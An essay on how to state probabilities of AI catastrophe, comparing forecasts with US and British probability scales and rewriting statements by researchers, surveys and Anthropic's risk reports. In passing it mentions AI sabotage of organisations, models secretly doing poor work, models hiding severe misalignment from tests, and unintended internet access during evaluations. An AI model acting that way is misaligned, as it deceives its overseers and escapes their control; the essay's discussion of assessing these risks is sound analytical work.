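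The evidence on whether numbers bring forecasters more blame than words is mixed. In Collins and Mandel's experiments, forecasters who used numbers were judged more credible than those who used words if an unlikely event happened, and less credible if it did not. General Gray had been vague about the Bay of Pigs, and in 1977, sixteen years later, he was still troubled that he had not insisted on giving Kennedy a figure.

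The last objection is that decision-makers misuse numbers, by treating a guess as a measurement or by ignoring the warnings that come with it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide its future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that someone would separate the tables from the pages explaining how speculative they were, so they printed a red notice across each table saying that nobody should use it without the full cautions. Journalists cause the same problem when they quote a probability without its deadline or conditions. This is harder to prevent when the estimate is spoken, because the speaker can't print a warning on it.

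Critics feared that numerical probabilities would make officials rash. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information.

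But the experiments also showed that giving numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those whose judgement was already poor. An agency that asks untrained staff for percentages may therefore get estimates that are clearer but too extreme. The researchers think training could correct this.

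## How should an estimate of AI catastrophe be stated?

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. American intelligence analysts have no official word for a probability that low, because their scale of probability terms starts at 1%. The table compares this estimate and three others with the American and British scales.

| Estimate | US term | UK term |
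|---|---|---|
| 0.38%: superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | None | Remote chance |
| 5%: AI researchers, extinction or similar disempowerment | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | Remote chance |
| 10%: panel of AI experts, global catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 25%: summit attendees, extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The 5% is exactly on a boundary of the American scale, so an analyst could use either term. On the British scale, 10% and 25% are roughly the lowest figures in their bands, and 22% would have no term. Such boundary cases will be common because AI risk estimates and the scales' boundaries both tend to be round numbers.

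Most other published medians also fall near the bottom of these scales. College graduates gave 2%, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament 3%, and the American public 15%. Even the worried group in the 2024 study gave 20%, the upper limit of "very unlikely". The summit attendees gave 25%, which is unusually high for a group of experts but only one band further up. Using the scales' words instead of numbers would therefore hide most of the disagreement about AI. A British analyst would call both the superforecasters' and the researchers' figures a "remote chance", although they differ by a factor of 13.

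### When "almost no chance" is bad advice

People often take official words for likelihood as advice about what to expect. If they hear that there is "almost no chance" of rain, meaning 5%, they can reasonably leave their umbrellas at home. Such words are poorly suited to extinction risk, because a 5% chance of extinction could justify far more effort than a 60% chance of a change of government.

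"Almost no chance" probably also directs attention to the wrong outcome, by making readers think of reasons why a catastrophe would not happen. Marie Juanchich and colleagues found this effect with "unlikely", though they did not test "almost no chance". "Remote chance" might do better, since it at least implies there is a chance.

Other official terms can overstate an estimate. A campaigner who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might call it "a realistic possibility", which means about 40 to 50% on the British scale.

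On the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" means any chance below 1%, so it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. An agency could add further bands, each ten times smaller than the last. Until one does, "about 4 in 1,000" describes the superforecasters' estimate more clearly than any official term.

### What still works

The intelligence agencies' other habits are better suited to estimates of AI catastrophe. An analyst who writes that a coup is unlikely this year has named an event and a deadline, and an AI researcher can do the same. She can also put the number in the sentence itself, where readers are most likely to understand it. She may add a word such as "unlikely" beside the number. Doing so did not improve understanding in David Mandel and Daniel Irwin's experiment, but it does no great harm if she says which scale the word comes from and never uses it without the number.

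A separate statement of confidence is harder to adapt. Almost any honest forecaster would have low confidence in an estimate of extinction by 2100, so the rating would give readers little information. It is more useful to say what news would change the estimate and by how much.

The climate panel's rules on poor evidence would bar nearly every p(doom), while the intelligence agencies' rule would require analysts to give one. The agencies' rule suits governments better, because governments must decide what to do about AI before the evidence is good.

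### Three statements, rewritten

Evan Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A fuller version, using only what he has said publicly, would be:

*Evan Hubinger puts the probability that AI will kill every human being by September 2036 at more than 10%. This is his own estimate, not Anthropic's. He considers current models low-risk and is worried about superintelligence that arises from AI improving itself. Not stated: an upper limit, whether he has allowed for other people's opinions, whether he counts deaths from people misusing AI, what precautions he assumes, and how good he thinks the evidence is.*

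The first sentence replaces "it" with an event and "the next decade" with a date, which makes it harder for a journalist to misreport ten years as four. It also changes his "could" to "will", an interpretation that is almost certainly right. The second sentence keeps his opinion from being mistaken for a company's finding, and the third makes clear that he is not afraid of the chatbots readers use at work.

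The rewritten statement doesn't use a word from a scale because "more than 10%" is compatible with every term on the American scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". An interviewer with time for only one more question should ask Hubinger for an upper limit.

The second example is *New Scientist*'s headline from January 2024, "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The survey behind it supports this version:

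*In October 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no deadline, and 15% of the people invited to the survey took part. Not stated: how much of the 5% was for extinction alone, and how good the respondents thought their evidence was.*

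The new version restores the mention of disempowerment, shows how much the scientists disagreed and lets readers take into account who replied. It is too long for a headline, but "AI researchers' typical estimate of extinction or similar disaster: 5%" would fit.

Katja Grace's team can be fairly confident that the researchers who replied would typically answer about 5% to this question, but that doesn't justify confidence that the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A reporter who writes that the team has "high confidence in the 5% figure" would have to say whether the confidence is in the typical answer or in the probability of catastrophe.

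The third example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A careless report might say that experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. With its conditions restored, it would read:

*If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in 2030, it is very unlikely (10%) that AI will directly cause a global catastrophe by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, there is almost no chance that it will (2%). A global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people within five years. These are the median answers of AI experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the words come from the US intelligence scale. The medians do not show how far the experts disagreed, what safety measures they assumed, or how good they thought their evidence was.*

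The statement includes both conditions because a reader who sees only the first may forget the "if". It also shows the weakness of the official words, since "almost no chance" here describes a 1 in 50 chance of more than 800 million deaths. A reader can at least notice this when the number appears beside the words.

The statement does not say how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and nobody can work it out reliably from the medians. When asked without any assumption about progress, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and r were the probability of rapid progress, the figures for 2100 would require

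10r + 2(1 − r) = 5,

so r would be about 38%. The same calculation gives 25% from the figures for 2050 and 24% from those for 2030. One consistent person would get the same r each time. The medians do not, because different experts can be in the middle for different questions, and because progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

### What does a company mean by "low"?

AI companies publish official assessments of the risk from their own models, usually in words rather than as a number like a p(doom). Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 rates four threats and defines catastrophic risk broadly, as the risk of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

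| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that uses it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research speeds up dangerously | "Very low" |
| People with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic's summary gives no probabilities or deadlines for these ratings. One reader could take "very low" to mean 2%, while another could take it to mean one in a million. The last rating is the most informative because it separates uncertainty from the level of risk.

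The company uses numbers elsewhere in the document. It prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It also estimates that a model secretly doing poor work would probably not make a particular safety experiment take more than four times as long. Its staff could presumably have given a rough range for "very low" as well.

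Anthropic's risk assessments include a distinction that most p(doom) figures lack. They cover both how much risk its models add to that from other companies' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ because a company could add very little danger to an industry that was already very dangerous.

An earlier attempt to explain "very low" risk did little to clarify it, because the explanation relied on another vague term, "significant". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" in the sense that its models did not pose "a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe.

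Ratings without numbers can still show whether a risk is thought to be rising or falling. In a later update, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than" it was for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has grown by a tenth or tenfold.

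The reason for the August change makes the new word, "low", harder to interpret, because the word now reflects both likelihood and confidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's argument that its main claims would imply a "very low" risk, but that it chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty".

This can be sound reasoning. If a company is certain that a risk is 0.1%, and then comes to think there is a one in five chance that it is really 2%, its overall estimate should rise to about 0.5%. But someone who sees only the new rating cannot tell whether the company has found a new danger or has lost faith in its tests. A new danger might call for restrictions on the model, while lost faith in the tests might call for better ones. The August rating also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is, because Anthropic defines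 the risk as expected harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 comes closer to the language of intelligence analysts in the headings of its argument. One heading describes its models as "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that shows up across many situations. An American intelligence analyst would read that as a 5 to 20% chance. Anthropic may well mean a much lower probability, but readers can't tell that from the heading.

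Anthropic supports its claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" with four other claims, which call it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds. Suppose each ground alone would reduce an even chance to one in three, which halves the odds. If the four were independent, together they would reduce the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If they all rested on the same assumption, together they might support only one in three. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says many of its claims would fail if its models were good at hiding what they do, so the grounds are at least partly shared. Because Anthropic states these likelihoods only in words, readers cannot check how it got from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

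Companies do not have to use the same words in the same way. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing such risks, Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A published scale would at least let readers see when two companies disagreed, but it would not make their claims cleanly verifiable, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control.

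The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments back, contains no official rating of this kind. It reports that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because so much is at stake. This is an honest account of the disagreement, but "implausible" might mean 0.01% or 5%, so readers can't tell how far apart the experts are.

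### Agreeing with the answer but not the evidence

Outside reviewers have been better at separating likelihood from confidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

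The two judgements are compatible because the reviewers relied mainly on a different reason, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A householder might think her lock is useless but still agree that nobody is about to burgle her home, because the street is quiet. METR's best guess could change as models become more capable, just as her opinion would change if the street became less quiet.

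Weak tests affect the likelihood too. Suppose a company starts with a 10% credence that its model is dangerously misaligned, tests it and finds nothing. The credence should fall to about 1% if the tests would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if they would catch 30%. Mowshowitz points out that, until events at OpenAI prompted a review, Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 occasions on which its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation. Someone who learned this should put less weight on the company having seen no sign of something worse.

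How much to trust the review also depends on what the reviewers saw. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had expressed a similar mixture of views before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February document did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August document. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.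 Neither a single word such as "low" nor a single percentage could have conveyed both judgements.

### The case for dropping the number

Isaac King argues that people trying to reduce AI risk should stop using the term p(doom). He thinks it is ambiguous and persuades nobody. Explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone both seem odd to most people, so a listener who hears them together may dismiss both. He points out that people convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without leading with probabilities.

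King recommends plain language for general audiences, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Two years later, Jacob Coxon used much the same phrase when he resigned, and his warning was viewed more than 100 million times. That fits King's advice, but Hubinger's percentage also spread widely, so the episode doesn't show that words work better than numbers.

A commenter on King's essay compares p(doom) with the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close humanity is to disaster. The commenter thinks the clock worked because everyone understood it as a plea to politicians to change course, not as a measured probability. The commenter would be more convinced by a researcher's explanation of how some development raises or lowers the risk than by a small change in a number that looks arbitrary.

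Another objection is that a p(doom) sounds like a fact of nature, although it depends on what people do. Someone who hears "20%" may not ask what would reduce it. The usual reply is that hardly anyone can change the probability much alone, so an individual can forecast AI as she would forecast the weather. This reply is fair for most individuals but not for governments or the heads of AI companies, who would be forecasting the results of their own decisions.

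Harford asks what the forecasts are for, since people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Laptops and game consoles later took much of the market. A government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) could be just as unprepared if it did not know how the catastrophe might happen.

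### The case for keeping it

Vague words about AI risk also let people avoid saying what they think. A climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call the risk in their field "high", even if only the AI researcher thinks it will probably kill her children. Some people who work on AI safety are cheerful and rarely mention how bad they think things are, but they will usually tell you if you ask for a number.

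Numbers also make large disagreements quick to spot. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Suppose they agreed that a ban on superintelligence would remove the risk but do as much harm as a 5% chance of doom. Tegmark should then support the ban and Ball should oppose it, and further argument about its harms would be unlikely to change either man's mind. Two people with estimates of 30% and 70% should both support the ban, so they would gain little by arguing over whose estimate was right.

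Another of King's commenters gives a different reason to keep numbers. Many people had dismissed arguments about humanity's long-term future as a kind of mathematical blackmail, in which a tiny probability justified any expense because so many lives were at stake. They took the danger more seriously when the people making these arguments stressed that the probability was not tiny. The commenter thinks "likely" would persuade the average person better than "50% likely". But a sceptic who suspects blackmail needs at least a rough number to tell whether the argument depends on a tiny probability.

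The critics' strongest point is that a number looks clear when it isn't. Most listeners realise that "I'm worried about AI" is vague and may ask what the speaker means, but "My p(doom) is 40%" seems to need no explanation, so two people can compare their figures without noticing that they mean different events. This is a better argument against the term "p(doom)" than against numbers. King himself recommends that people who understand probability specify exactly which events they mean, and a number is useful once they have.

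### Other ways to state the risk

A speaker can split a p(doom) into the probability that someone builds a certain kind of AI and the probability of catastrophe if they do. This shows whether two people disagree about the pace of progress or about the danger. A speaker can also give separate probabilities for two deadlines. She might say 1% by 2030 and 40% by 2100 if she thinks that present methods will not lead to human-level AI, but that later methods will and the result will be hard to control.

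Giving separate estimates for different policies answers the complaint about fatalism. A person who estimates the risk at 20% without an international treaty and 5% with one tells a minister much more than a person who says only 12.5%, even if the first person thinks a treaty is as likely as not and so would also say 12.5% overall. But the difference between her two figures may not be the treaty's effect. Governments might agree to a treaty only after a frightening accident, and AI might be more dangerous in a world where such an accident had happened. She should say whether she means the risk if the minister signs the treaty or the risk in worlds where governments agree to one.

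Giving a range is honest but ambiguous. "1 to 40%" could mean the speaker has no single credence, that she expects new evidence to move her estimate within those limits, or that experts she respects disagree that much. It also spans three bands of the US intelligence community's probability scale, from "almost no chance" to "unlikely", so no single term describes it. The speaker should say which meaning she intends, and give a best estimate within the range if she has one.

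Forecasters can also spread their probability over several outcomes, as the experts in Alexander Saeri's survey did. MIT FutureTech publishes a chart of their average answers. One of King's commenters suggests measures that do not mention doom, such as the probability that world population or economic output will fall by a given amount and stay below its earlier peak for a given time. This would replace "permanent", which nobody can observe, with a measurable period.

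Estimates of smaller harms are the easiest to state well. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 at 62%. That counts as "likely" on both governments' scales, and people will be able to check whether the disaster happened. The AI forecasters that Harford describes estimate a range of losses, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They also put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, which readers can compare with the figure for AI. But a minister who received only the forecasts of smaller harms would still have to guess how likely AI was to kill everyone, and her guess would affect her decisions even if she didn't write it down.
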